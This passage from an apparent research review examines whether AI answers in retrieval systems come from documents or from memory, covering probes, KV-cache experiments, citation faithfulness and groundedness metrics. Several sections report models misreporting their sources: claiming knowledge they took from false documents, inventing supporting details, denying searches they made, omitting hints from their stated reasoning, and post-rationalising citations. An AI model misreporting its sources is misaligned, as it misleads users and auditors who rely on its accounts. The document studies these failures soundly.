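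WikiMIA's labels have a similar problem, because the nine models date from 2024 and may have trained on many of the 2023 pages that the benchmark counts as unseen. *MIA-Tuner* (2024) had already called WikiMIA somewhat outdated for newer models and moved the cutoff to March 2024. Yu and colleagues say that the unseen pages start in February 2018, which would make the problem worse. If the models had trained on the pages labeled unseen, a high AUC would suggest that the detector was responding to something other than whether a page was in the training data.

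Stronger methods have not made training data easy to detect either. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained many reference models, a compute-intensive approach that earlier studies of language models had mostly avoided. Their attack beat chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Their models had at most a billion parameters, and larger ones may memorise more. Running Yu and colleagues' detector on MIMIR's passages, with a model trained on the Pile, would be a fairer test because the labels would be right and there would be no date gap.

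### Copying from the context and recalling from the weights

Other researchers have looked for the parts of a model that copy from the prompt and the parts that recall facts from memory. Each layer has attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Some attention heads, called copying heads, mainly copy tokens from the prompt. Feed-forward networks seem to hold much of a model's factual knowledge.

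*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) used this division to detect hallucinations in RAG answers. It computed two scores for each token.

- The context score concerns an attention head. It takes the 10% of context tokens that the head attends to most, averages their final hidden states, and measures how similar the average is to the hidden state of the token in the answer.
- The memory score concerns a feed-forward network. It converts the hidden states just before and just after the network into probabilities for the next word, and measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ.

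ReDeEP adds the memory scores from selected late layers and subtracts the context scores of selected copying heads, with a weight for each type of score. A high result predicts a hallucination. In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher average context scores in faithful answers than in hallucinated ones. On human-labelled answers, the method's AUC was 0.73–0.82 across three Llama models.

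Sun and colleagues also tested these components by adding noise to the copying heads or amplifying the selected feed-forward networks. These changes affected the probability of faithful answers much more than the same changes to other heads and networks. This shows that the components affect the answer, which a probe can't show because it only detects correlation.

However, the labels behind these results record whether the document supports an answer, not which source the model used. If a model recalls 1862 and the document also contains 1862, the answer counts as faithful. The memory score is also an indirect measure of recall, since it records any change a feed-forward network makes to the prediction. The score was lower when the model had the right answer in memory than when it hallucinated, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean the model has retrieved a fact. Sun and colleagues call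 both scores proxies.

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for an internal switch between answering from memory and answering from the supplied text. They gave models a false statement such as "Paris is in England", an instruction to follow or ignore it, and a question about where Paris is. After further training on this task, versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2 answered as instructed 85–95% of the time.

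The researchers then copied internal activity between runs that differed only in the instruction, to find the layers that changed the answer. In each model, moving the hidden state along a single direction in one layer switched the answer from "England" to "France" or back. The same direction worked in versions of the models without the extra training, even when the prompt contained no instruction.

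*Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (2025) tested the switch on other tasks where a model's expectations interfere with its answer. The switch had little effect, and adjusting its strength only lowered accuracy. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes another internal direction, which represents how common each word is in general. This direction's influence falls as a model reads more coherent text but stays high when the words are shuffled. A model can therefore rely less on this kind of "prior" as it reads, without any change in how it recalls facts.

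Minder and colleagues could confirm that their switch worked because its two positions gave different answers. If the document correctly placed Paris in France, both positions would give "France", and they could not use the answer to confirm what the switch's position meant.

A model's answer may not have a single source. Brink and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues, which found that remembered and retrieved facts travel through largely separate attention circuits and that neither suppresses the other. When a remembered fact and a retrieved fact agree, both may contribute to the same word.

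### What would count as ground truth?

To validate a detector of source use, researchers need answers whose source they know by some other means. AttriWiki nearly meets this requirement for answers with one possible source, since a model cannot copy a name that isn't in its prompt. It is less certain that a model must copy a name it failed to produce in three tests, because the full passage may help it recall the name.

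Labels based on conflict record which source the model followed when its memory and the document disagreed. Brink and colleagues object that a probe trained on these labels may learn how the model resolves disagreements, which doesn't help when there is no disagreement. Closed-book labels record what a model can recall without the document, so they don't show which source it uses when the document is present. Labels based on training data are weaker still, because a model may have seen a page without remembering the fact in question.

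Yu and colleagues suggest three approaches: experiments that force a model to use one source, direct changes to its internal activity, and comparison with human judgments of which source it used. Human judgments seem the least promising, since people reading the answer can't see how the model produced it. Forcing the model to use one source gives reliable labels, but only for cases where the other source is unavailable.

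Changing the internal activity could provide evidence even when the page and the model's memory agree. Suppose a model reads a page that gives 1862 and answers 1862. Researchers could run it again with 1871 on the page, then copy only the output of the copying heads from the second run into the first. If the answer changed to 1871, the original answer would have depended on what those heads carried from the page. To test memory, researchers could replace the activity that recalls the year with activity from a question about another university. If each change altered the answer on its own, both sources would have contributed.

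This kind of experiment has two weaknesses. Putting 1871 into a model that also recalls 1862 creates an internal conflict, so the model may behave differently than it did originally, as it may in a false-fact test. Other parts of the model may also compensate for the change. When Yu and colleagues replaced the hidden state at the last token with the one from the run without the document, their detector's AUC changed by less than 0.01. They think later layers recovered the missing information from other tokens.

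Labels would be more convincing if several different interventions agreed on them, in models whose training facts the researchers had chosen. A probe would then have to predict the results of those interventions for questions on which the document and the model's memory agree. Neither Brink and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues tested their methods this way.

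## Can a model report which source it used?

The simplest way to find out which source a model used is to ask it. After an assistant answers 1862 to the question about the University of Southampton, a user can ask whether the year came from the page or from memory. The model will reply, but the reply may be plausible text unrelated to how the model produced the answer.

### What would make the reply trustworthy

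Lindsey (2026) proposes criteria for judging a model's description of its own internal state in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The description must be accurate. It must also depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description. That influence must be internal, so a description that the model works out by reading its own earlier output does not qualify.

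Accuracy alone is weak evidence that a model can report which source it used. If nine in ten of an assistant's answers come from its documents, a model that always replies "the document" is right 90% of the time. A model could also reply "the document" after checking that its answer appears there, as any reader of the conversation could.

Lindsey tested whether the reports of Anthropic's Claude models about their own replies causally depend on their earlier internal states. A model read a sentence and had to give the word that came to mind, but Lindsey replaced its reply with an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say the word, the model usually called it an accident. When Lindsey added the internal pattern for "bread" to the model's activity while it read the sentence, the model accepted the word as intended more often and made up a reason for it. Adding the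 pattern after the reply did not have this effect, so the model's report depended partly on its state before the reply.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly, but Lindsey describes such abilities as highly unreliable. In a related test, the same two models noticed and named an inserted pattern only about 20% of the time. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models can detect that something unusual has happened inside them but can't reliably identify what it was.

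### The key-value cache

A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. To avoid processing that text again, the model stores two lists of numbers for every earlier token at every layer, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. This store is the key-value cache. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token with each stored key to get a weight $a_i$, and then adds up the values:

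$$\text{information read from earlier tokens} = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

The key therefore affects how much a later token draws on an earlier one, and the value is what the later token receives.

A token's key and value also depend on the text before it. The question "What is the capital of France?" produces different cached keys and values after a sentence about Paris than after a sentence about snow. So the cache can hold information about how the model processed a question, even when the wording of the question and answer is the same.

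### Editing the cache before asking about the source

In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) used the cache to study how models produce source reports. They tested two OLMo 3 models and two Qwen3 models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They started with 155 simple facts, such as capitals, chemical symbols and authors, and kept those each model could recall.

In each run, a model read a one-sentence document and answered a question. Its instructions were to use a relevant document even if it conflicted with memory, and otherwise to answer from memory. The researchers then asked the model for the source of its answer and allowed only the replies "context" and "knowledge".

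| Document | Answer | Expected report | Possible source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | Context | Document, memory or both |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | Context | Document |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | Knowledge | Memory |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | Knowledge | Memory |

Afendulev and colleagues considered three explanations for the reports. The model might reread the document, check whether the answer fits its stored knowledge, or read a trace it left in the cache while answering. To distinguish between these explanations, they edited the cache after the model answered and before asking it about the source.

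If a model rereads the document to report its source, changing the document should change the report. The researchers took runs in which a model had read "Tokyo" in a document and given it as the answer, then either deleted the document from the cache or replaced it with an irrelevant one. None of the reports changed in any of the four models, although the models could quote the replacement document. The researchers also took runs in which a model had answered "Paris" from memory and inserted a document that named Paris after the answer had been given. None of those reports changed either.

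Next, the researchers paired runs that had the same question and answer but different documents. For example, the model reported "context" in a run where the document named Paris, and "knowledge" in a run where the document was the sentence about snow. They copied the cached state of the question and answer from one run into the other, but left the receiving run's document in place. Every report changed to match the run that supplied the state. The answer was "Paris" in both runs, so a judgment about whether Paris is correct cannot explain the change. Copying the state from a run of the same kind did not change any reports.

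With Wikipedia paragraphs in place of the one-sentence documents, 97.2–100% of reports followed the copied state.

### Steering the report

The researchers then looked for the part of the cached state that mattered. In the two smaller models, they calculated the average difference between the values stored with a supporting document and those stored with an irrelevant one:

$$d = \text{mean}(V_{\text{supporting}} - V_{\text{irrelevant}}), \qquad V' = V \pm \alpha d$$

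Here $V$ stands for the cached values at one layer, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The researchers calculated separate directions $d$ for the question and the answer at each layer. They used some kinds of fact to find the directions and other kinds to test them.

Adding $d$ pushed the report towards "context", and subtracting it pushed the report towards "knowledge". At $\alpha = 3$, steering changed 98.9–100% of reports, while random changes of the same size affected at most 1.1%. At $\alpha = 1$, which matches the size of the average difference between the two kinds of run, steering changed at most 43% of reports in any condition.

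Smaller changes were enough to alter the models' reports when the researchers edited the keys as well as the values. Copying only the components along the fitted directions from one run to another, without amplifying them, changed 97.9% of OLMo's reports and all of Qwen's. Copying everything except those components changed only 1.1% of OLMo's reports and none of Qwen's, so nearly all of the effect depended on a small part of the cached state.

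### What the trace may record

These results are strong evidence that the reports depend on a trace left while the model was answering. They satisfy Lindsey's requirement of causal dependence, and the copying experiment shows that the models were not just reading the visible text.

The results are less informative about accuracy, because the percentages cover only runs in which the model first gave the expected answer and report. In all but one condition, 92–100% of runs qualified. For the smaller OLMo model with irrelevant documents, 81–82% did, mainly because the model refused to answer in the others. When the document was false or irrelevant, the answer had only one likely source, so the reports were usually right.

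When the document named Paris, the models reported "context" as expected, but nobody can check those reports because the models could also have answered from memory. The trace may record only that the document contained the answer, whether or not the model used it. If so, an assistant that answered 1862 from memory would still report "the document" when the retrieved page also gave 1862. The models also had no option to report that both sources had contributed.

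In three of the four models, copying only the question's state changed 75–100% of reports, while copying only the answer's state changed at most 3%. The models computed the question's state before writing any of the answer, so much of the trace may represent how the document relates to the question. However, a model could already have selected its source by then.

Another experiment links the trace more closely to source selection. Steering the two smaller models while they answered switched 51–71% of answers from the document's false fact to the remembered one, and 73–85% in the other direction. But making a document seem irrelevant would also lead a model to answer from memory, so this result does not show that the trace records which source the model used.

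Afendulev and colleagues also held a false document fixed and changed only the instruction to trust it or not. In the runs they kept, the models reported "knowledge" when they ignored the document, so the presence of a relevant document was not enough to make them report "context". But the document contradicted those answers, so the report could still have depended on whether the document supported the answer.

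*Cited but Unused* reports that in five of six open models, the probability of the answer and the model's uncertainty about it, measured with the documents present, did not show whether the answer came from memory. The paper did not examine the cache, which may contain information that the output probabilities lack.

### Do larger models report their sources accurately?

Studies of larger and commercial models have mostly tested simpler kinds of self-report. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell recall from guessing when they have no documents. The questions were about US economic data, such as the inflation rate in June 2023. The models chose from a list in which each value appeared twice, once as something the model knows and once as a guess.

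GPT-5 reported knowing the value for 38% of the facts. In a separate test that did not ask for such reports, it chose the right value for 76% of a controlled subset, where chance would give about 27%. It was also right about 61% of the facts it had reported not knowing. When the researchers asked for predictions and told it to answer as if it were an earlier date, its reports of prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy hardly changed. The model still used its memory but reported doing so less often. An instruction to answer only from the documents might affect source reports in a similar way.

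Models can also claim to know something they took from a document. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, gave eight models false documents and asked them to write out their reasoning. An automatic check looked at the answers that followed the document and flagged those that claimed independent knowledge of the false fact. It flagged between 3.6% (DeepSeek R1) and 15.2% (Llama 4 Maverick) of these answers, but about 40% of the flags were false alarms, so the true rates are lower. In one correctly flagged answer, Llama supported a document that placed The Hague in Douglas County by claiming to have found a nonexistent Nebraska village of that name.

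These rates include only answers that explicitly claimed independent knowledge, so the other answers did not necessarily credit the document. The study also did not measure how often models credit a document for something they remembered, which is the more likely mistake in RAG.

A model's report of which source it used may reflect what is generally true of models or subjects rather than what it did itself. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), models ranked names by how well they recognised them. The rankings correlated with how widely other models knew the names (about 0.6) but almost not at all with each model's own record. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' descriptions of themselves predicted their behaviour no better than other models' self-descriptions did. A model might similarly reply "the document" because RAG assistants usually answer from documents.

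Source reports may become less reliable later in a conversation. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested whether six open models could tell words that a user had supplied from words they had generated. When asked immediately, the models correctly identified all of their own words. When asked after a series of words, they correctly identified 66% of the supplied words and 48% of their own, where guessing would give 50%.

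A similar problem may occur when a model reports its searches, although that task doesn't involve recalled facts. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Reproducible post-tool confabulation in the 2026 World Cup widget*, describes ChatGPT denying searches it had made earlier in the conversation.

### When the model writes out its reasoning

Reasoning models often write phrases such as "the document states" or "I recall" before answering. These phrases may leave out what influenced the answer, though they might seem more reliable than a later report because the model writes them while it is working.

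*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open reasoning models by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7–89.9% of cases, depending on the model. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but 28.6% of the answers shown to users. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports similar figures, 87.8% and 32.8%, for 10,506 cases. Some of the hints were improper, such as information the model was not supposed to have, so models may acknowledge ordinary documents more often.

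The rest of the reasoning may also reveal little about the source. Jeripity Venkata compared 71 pairs of responses in which a model followed a false document under one instruction and rejected it under another. Once phrases that named a source were removed, the reasoning in these pairs was almost as similar (0.784 on a similarity scale) as in pairs with matching answers (0.817). For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same three facts about the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki whether it accepted or rejected a document calling him a politician. Because the comparison left out the source phrases, it does not show whether those phrases were accurate.

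A model's earlier written reasoning can also become a source for its answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, Li, Shi and Li (2026) had models reason from one version of a document, then changed the document before they answered. When the models continued from their old reasoning, 65.6–87.0% of answers repeated its outdated conclusion. Giving gpt-oss-20b the same reasoning and the new document in a separate request raised the share of its answers that followed the new document from 24.0% to 78.0% on HotpotQA. After a change like this, a model's report that its answer came "from the document" could be true of the earlier version but not of the one the user can see.

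Afendulev and colleagues switched off Qwen's reasoning, so their results do not show whether a reasoning model would rely on the same kind of cached trace. It could instead identify its source by reading its written reasoning. Such a report would fail Lindsey's test of internality, but it could still be accurate if the reasoning recorded the source correctly.

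## Does a correct citation show that the answer came from the cited document?

A correct citation shows only that the cited page supports the answer. If an assistant answers 1862 and cites the University of Southampton's page, the model may have recalled the year and then cited a page that happened to agree, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. Most readers will still assume that the year came from the page, and users see citations more often than any other kind of report about a source.

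### What makes a citation faithful

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the cited document supports the statement and causally influenced it. They also require that the system retrieved the document and gave it to the model as context.

The paper's example is the question "What is the capital of Germany?" One document says that Berlin is the capital, and another says only that Berlin has the best nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" in every case below.

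| How the model reached the answer | Document it cites | Correct citation? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read it in the document about the capital | Capital | Yes | Yes |
| Recalled it, then found a document that agreed | Capital | Yes | No |
| Recalled it, then found a document containing the word "Berlin" | Night-life | No | No |
| Recalled it because the night-life document mentioned Berlin | Night-life | No | No |

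The text is the same in the first two rows, but in the second, the citation is correct even though the model didn't get the answer from the document. In the last row, the document influenced the answer but doesn't support it, so the citation is incorrect.

Wallat and colleagues derive two tests from the definition. The first test changes the relevant fact in the cited document, and the model should then change its answer or reach the same answer in another way. The second test adds irrelevant text to the context, and if the answer stays the same, the citation should too. Their experiment uses the second test.

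### The planted-words experiment

The researchers tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. They took their questions from a set of 1,444 in the Natural Questions dataset.

1. For each question, a search of Wikipedia found 30 passages of about 100 tokens. A second model ranked them, and Command R+ answered from the best five, with citations.
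2. The researchers took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to a different document.
3. They asked the question again with the altered document in the context.
4. They counted the citation as post-rationalised if the model now cited the altered document for that phrase.

| Document that received the phrase | Cases | Model cited it for the phrase |
|---|---|---|
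| A random document | 1,344 | 12% |
| One the model had judged relevant but not cited | 702 | 57% |
| One the model had cited for something else | 829 | 55% |

The paper reports that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful, but its percentages cover only the cases where the model repeated the planted phrase in its new answer, which were 63–70% of the total. Counting all 702 cases would reduce the 57% to between 36% and 40%. The 12% figure is likewise 116 out of 936 cases, not out of all 1,344. None of these figures measures how often citations are unfaithful in ordinary use, where nobody plants phrases in the documents.

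### Memory or matching words?

The experiment doesn't show that the answers came from memory. The document that originally supported the answer normally stayed in the context, so the model could have read the answer there both times and then cited whichever document contained the same words. A citation that moves shows that the model places citations by matching words, which it could do whether it had read the answer or recalled it.

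Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a smaller open model, Qwen2.5 7B, and added a control without planted words. In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. They then added four words from that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

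The table shows how often the citation followed the planted words, after subtracting the control rate.

| Question set | Words planted in a retrieved but uncited passage | Words planted in a passage from another question |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 10.8% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 7.6% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 4.4% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 2.1% |

The control rate for the uncited passages is zero by design. Removing the planted words restores the original prompt, and the model then repeats its original answer because it always picks the most probable next token. The planted words therefore explain the whole effect.

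The control matters more when the altered passage is one that the answer already cited for another sentence. The researchers selected such passages, so the model cites them 100% of the time without the planted words. With the planted words, it cites them 79–90% of the time if any citation of the passage counts, so that rate is not evidence of widespread post-rationalisation. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the matching sentence, the rate was 11–20%. Wallat and colleagues describe counting citations for the planted phrase, so their 55% may not have this problem, but they had no control to confirm it.

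The scoring explains only part of the gap between 57% and 14%. Khan and Bhuyan counted every case, including those in which the model didn't repeat the planted words. Without any planting, the words reappeared in 60–74% of answers, so counting only the cases in which they reappeared would raise 14.0% to at most about 23%. The rest of the gap must come from other differences, such as the model, the planted phrases and the required citation format.

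Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that a model citing the cartoon passage could be following the prompt too literally. The prompt told it to answer only from the passages, and after the planting, the cartoon passage did contain words from the answer. They did not check by hand how often this explanation fits.

Evidence from inside a model also points to matching. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B on simple questions, once with a supporting document and once with an irrelevant one. They copied internal activity from one run to the other and measured whether the model was then more likely to start a citation or end the sentence. In one example, the question asked for Uganda's capital, and the supporting document said that it is Kampala. Copying the model's internal state at the word "Uganda" in the question could restore or remove the citation, although the question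 was the same in both runs. The state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences.

The model therefore seems to cite a document largely because it mentions the same name as the question. Amplifying the components involved also made the model add more than 90% of the citations it had wrongly left out, and barely changed the accuracy of its answers. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that citing can run in parallel with answering. But they studied only one model and did not trace how it produced its answers, so the two processes may overlap.

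### Citations on remembered answers

The false-fact test described earlier is a better test of memory. *Cited but Unused* applied it to 800 questions per model, replacing a date or other value throughout the retrieved passages, including their titles. The models still gave the remembered value in 1.2% (Qwen2.5 0.5B) to 15.7% (Llama 3.1 8B) of claims.

The four models with at least three billion parameters cited a passage for 187 of their 199 remembered claims, or 94%. They cited passages at about the same rate for claims taken from the context, so a citation gave almost no information about whether a claim came from memory or from the context.

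These citations were wrong because the edited passages gave a different value. With the original passages, the same citations could have been correct, and a reader would not have noticed that the answers came from memory. This is an inference, since a model may behave differently when the passages are true. Qwen2.5 7B kept the remembered value for 4.6% of claims when the false date was off by 2–5 years, and for 16.3% when it was off by 120–200 years, so some of the measured reliance on memory is probably a reaction to implausible dates.

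About a quarter of the largest Qwen model's answers were more useful because they gave both the passage's value and the one from the model's memory, and warned that the source seemed wrong.

### Three ways to attach citations

A system can add citations after it has answered or write them as part of the answer. The method it uses limits what a reader can learn from a citation about where the answer came from.

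| Method | Could the cited document have produced the answer? | What the method guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first, then search for support | No, because it arrived after the answer | The document was not the source, unless the system then rewrote the answer |
| Answer from documents, then attach citations in a separate step | Yes, if the model had already seen that document | Nothing about which document the model used |
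| Write the answer and citations together | Yes | The model had the document when it answered, if the citation points to a real one |

Wallat and colleagues call the first two methods unfaithful by design. That is right for answering first, but a little too strong for attaching citations later. A citation attached later may happen to point to the document that the model used, although the method has no way to check this.

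Writing the answer and its citations together makes a faithful citation possible but doesn't ensure one. Command R+ writes them together, and the planted words still often changed its citations. Its standard procedure also has it write the answer once without citations and then again with them, so the difference from adding citations afterward is partly one of degree.

When several documents support the same fact, which one the model cites may be weak evidence of where its answer came from. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) recorded GPT-5.4's web searches for everyday questions and chose 113 pairs of pages that supported the same fact. They rewrote one page of each pair either as continuous prose or with headings and lists, and had the model write its answer again. The model cited the structured version an average of 0.5 more times per answer, with no clear increase in total citations.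 The wording also differed slightly between versions, so formatting may not be the only cause.

Chance also affected the citations. When the researchers repeated the same request, the model changed its decision about whether to cite the page at all in 15% of cases. The model may have relied more on the structured pages, but the experiment measured only the citations they received.

Adding citations after the answer is written has practical advantages. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with citing while writing on four datasets, mostly using Llama 3.1 8B. Human evaluators found that the evidence supported every claim in 78% of responses with citations added afterwards, against 69% when the model cited as it wrote. On a set of open-ended questions, the best method for adding citations afterwards included 75% of the expected citations,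 against 37% for its counterpart that cited while writing. On a fact-checking set, citing while writing scored higher for correctness (94% against 75%) but included far fewer of the expected citations (27% against 74%).

Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after the answer is generated for high-stakes uses such as medicine and law. They measured whether the cited documents support the answer, not whether the model used them. Their recommendation therefore makes sense for readers who want evidence they can check, but it would be a poor choice for an auditor who needs to know what produced the answer.

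In most research systems, the answer could have come from either the cited document or the model's memory. According to *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of the field, 58% of approaches that use external evidence retrieve it before writing the answer, and 18% retrieve it afterwards. Most of the others receive the evidence as part of the task.

### Search agents that begin with a guess

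Search agents can recall a likely answer and then look for a page that confirms it. *LiveBrowseComp* traced where the key information in each search query first appeared. In every model, more than half of the queries relied on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in earlier search results, and the share rose above 60% in later rounds. When a search returned evidence for the right answer, the agents used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

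Searching to confirm a guess can be reasonable, since good researchers also test hunches, but it complicates the definition of a faithful citation. Suppose an agent recalls 1862, searches for "University of Southampton 1862" and answers only because it finds a page that gives the same year. The citation could count as faithful because the page affected whether the agent gave the answer, even though the year came from memory.

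This may happen often. When *LiveBrowseComp* removed the supporting pages, the same models missed most of the questions they had answered correctly closed-book. One explanation is that they drop a remembered answer if they can't confirm it, although misleading pages may also have changed their answers.

Training agents to find correct answers doesn't seem to improve their citations. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5 7B, with rewards mainly for correct final answers. None followed the planted words significantly less often than the original model, and one followed them significantly more often on RAGTruth. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points. However, the agents received fixed passages instead of searching for their own, so their citations might be better in normal use.

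### Does the reader need to know?

Even if the answer came from the model's memory, a correct citation still seems to support a short claim when the page is reliable and the reader checks it. If the university's own history page gives 1862, a reader who opens it has good reason to believe the year. People also remember facts and then look up references for them, and nobody considers those references worthless.

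*Cited but Unused* disagrees, arguing that a passage cannot confirm a claim it did not produce, even if it matches the claim. That seems too strong. If the model recalled 1862 and the page independently gives 1862, the reader has two pieces of evidence.

The objection has more force when a system keeps looking until it finds a page that agrees. Suppose that a wrong date appears on 5% of the relevant pages, and that the errors are independent. A system that has recalled this date and reads one page has a 5% chance of finding support for it. If it can look through 20 pages and cite any that agrees, the chance is

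$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

The cited page supports the answer, but most of the other pages, which the reader doesn't see, contradict it. Knowing how the system chose the page would help.

Citations may also support only part of an answer. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a question asking how long Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer had citations for the word "novel" and for the title, which was already in the question, but none for "three months", the only fact the user had asked for. A reader who saw several citations might assume that they covered the whole sentence. If the system could report that the title came from the documents and the length of the coma came from the model's memory, the reader would know which part to check.

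Long documents make checking harder. A clinical guideline might contain the dose that an assistant gives but recommend it only for adults, and a reader who searches for the number may stop there without seeing the restriction. The cartoon passage with the planted words poses the same risk, because a reader looking for "Heath Ledger" will find the name. Wallat and colleagues argue that whether the model used the source matters most in fields such as law and medicine, where it takes expertise to judge whether a source supports an answer. But even if the model used the guideline, its answer could be unsafe, because the model could have missed the restriction too.

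### When nobody checks

The reply also relies on somebody opening the document. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in its answers from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. The links were either Google results for the answer's text or random links from other people's questions.

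Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%). Checking meant moving the mouse over a citation to see its web address, so they read the sources for even fewer answers. But the participants were paid volunteers with little at stake, and people with a medical or legal problem might check more often.

Average trust was 7.7 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, Ding and colleagues estimated that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and that the gain was 0.27 points smaller when the citations were random. The remaining gain of about 0.12 is too small to be sure of, though they conclude that even random citations increase trust. When people checked random citations, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations.

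In a larger experiment, *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) showed AI search results to a representative sample of US adults, with 4,927 participants across all conditions. Adding reference links raised trust in the results and willingness to share them, and broken, invalid or made-up links had the same effect as valid ones. References had a larger effect on people without a college degree and on people who had not worked in technology.

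The difference from the smaller experiment may be due to how obvious the bad citations were. Readers can tell from the address that a random link is about an unrelated subject, but they may have to open an invented reference to see that it is wrong. Li and Aral found that references encouraged people to click and to spend more time on the results, but people who trusted the results more tended to spend less time on them.

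Data from real use are mixed on whether people prefer citations that support the answer. *Search Arena* (2025) collected more than 12,000 votes from people comparing answers by AI search systems. In a sample of about 800 conversations, preference for an answer rose almost as much with the number of irrelevant citations (a coefficient of 0.27) as with the number of supporting ones (0.29). This is only a correlation, and a language model judged which citations gave support. On *SciArena* (2025), where people compare answers to questions about scientific literature, users clearly preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations. These users may know the subject better or be more used to reading references.

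Checks inside a system can miss bad citations too. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examined research systems in which one agent reads sources and takes notes, and another turns the notes into a report. In one case, the note-taking agent invented a method, including commands, for resizing a computer cluster on a schedule, and cited real documentation that did not contain it. In another, the final report accurately summarised an invented claim from the notes and kept its citations to real articles. Comparing that report with the notes would reveal no error, even though the cited articles do not contain the claim.

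## How do groundedness metrics score a correct answer that the documents do not support?

Developers can't read every answer, so they often use an automatic groundedness score, also called a faithfulness score, which estimates how much of an answer the retrieved documents support. The usual score doesn't measure whether a claim is true. If a model correctly recalls a fact that is missing from the documents, the score drops by as much as if the model had made the fact up. Several newer schemes distinguish the two cases, but some give the correct answer credit and others give it none.

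### From claims to a score

*Beyond Factual Accuracy* (2026) gives instructions for the standard method, which has two steps. A language model acting as judge first lists the factual claims in the answer. It then searches the documents for text that supports each claim and marks the claim "yes" or "no". Some systems use a small entailment model for the second step. The score is the share of claims with support:

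$$\text{groundedness} = \frac{\text{claims the documents support}}{\text{all claims in the answer}}$$

Suppose a model is asked when Neville Stanton's employer was founded, and the search finds only a page saying that Stanton works at the University of Southampton. The model answers, "Neville Stanton works at the University of Southampton, which was founded in 1862." The page supports one of the answer's two claims, so the answer scores 1/2. It would also score 1/2 if the model had invented the year 1871.

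The score depends on how much else the answer contains. If the model added eight details about Stanton from the page, the score would rise to 9/10, but the year, which is all the user asked for, would still be unsupported. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) warns that a single unsupported claim can lead to a bad decision. Its method labels each claim and combines the labels into a verdict on the whole answer.

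A model can get a high groundedness score without using the documents. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* also scores models that were never given the documents, checking their claims against the documents afterwards.

### Rules about outside knowledge

Judges follow different rules about outside knowledge. The instructions in *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) allow paraphrase and strict logical inference but classify a fact as hallucinated if only knowledge from outside the text supports it. *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* (2026), which scores conversations, accepts facts from the supplied passage or earlier in the conversation, but not new facts from the model's own knowledge.

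*Play Favorites* (2025) uses a much looser rule. Its judge calls an answer unfaithful only if it contradicts the context, or if it draws on the model's own knowledge when the task requires an answer based on the context. Otherwise the model may use its own knowledge, even if nobody can verify it. The Stanton answer would pass under this rule unless the user had asked for an answer from the documents. Two studies can therefore report very different "faithfulness" scores for the same answers.

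The "According to *P*, *s*" test by Rashkin and colleagues, described earlier, is called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS) and is a well-known strict standard. Its formal definition starts with statements that make sense on their own, then extends to statements that depend on the surrounding text. In the Stanton answer, "which was founded in 1862" has to become "The University of Southampton was founded in 1862" before anyone can compare it with the page. The page doesn't mention the founding, so the statement fails, and AIS has no separate category for true statements that fail. The definition also relies on a "generic speaker", an idealisation that Rashkin and colleagues say must be relaxed in practice. Annotators know different things, and one who knows the university's history may not notice that the page omits it.

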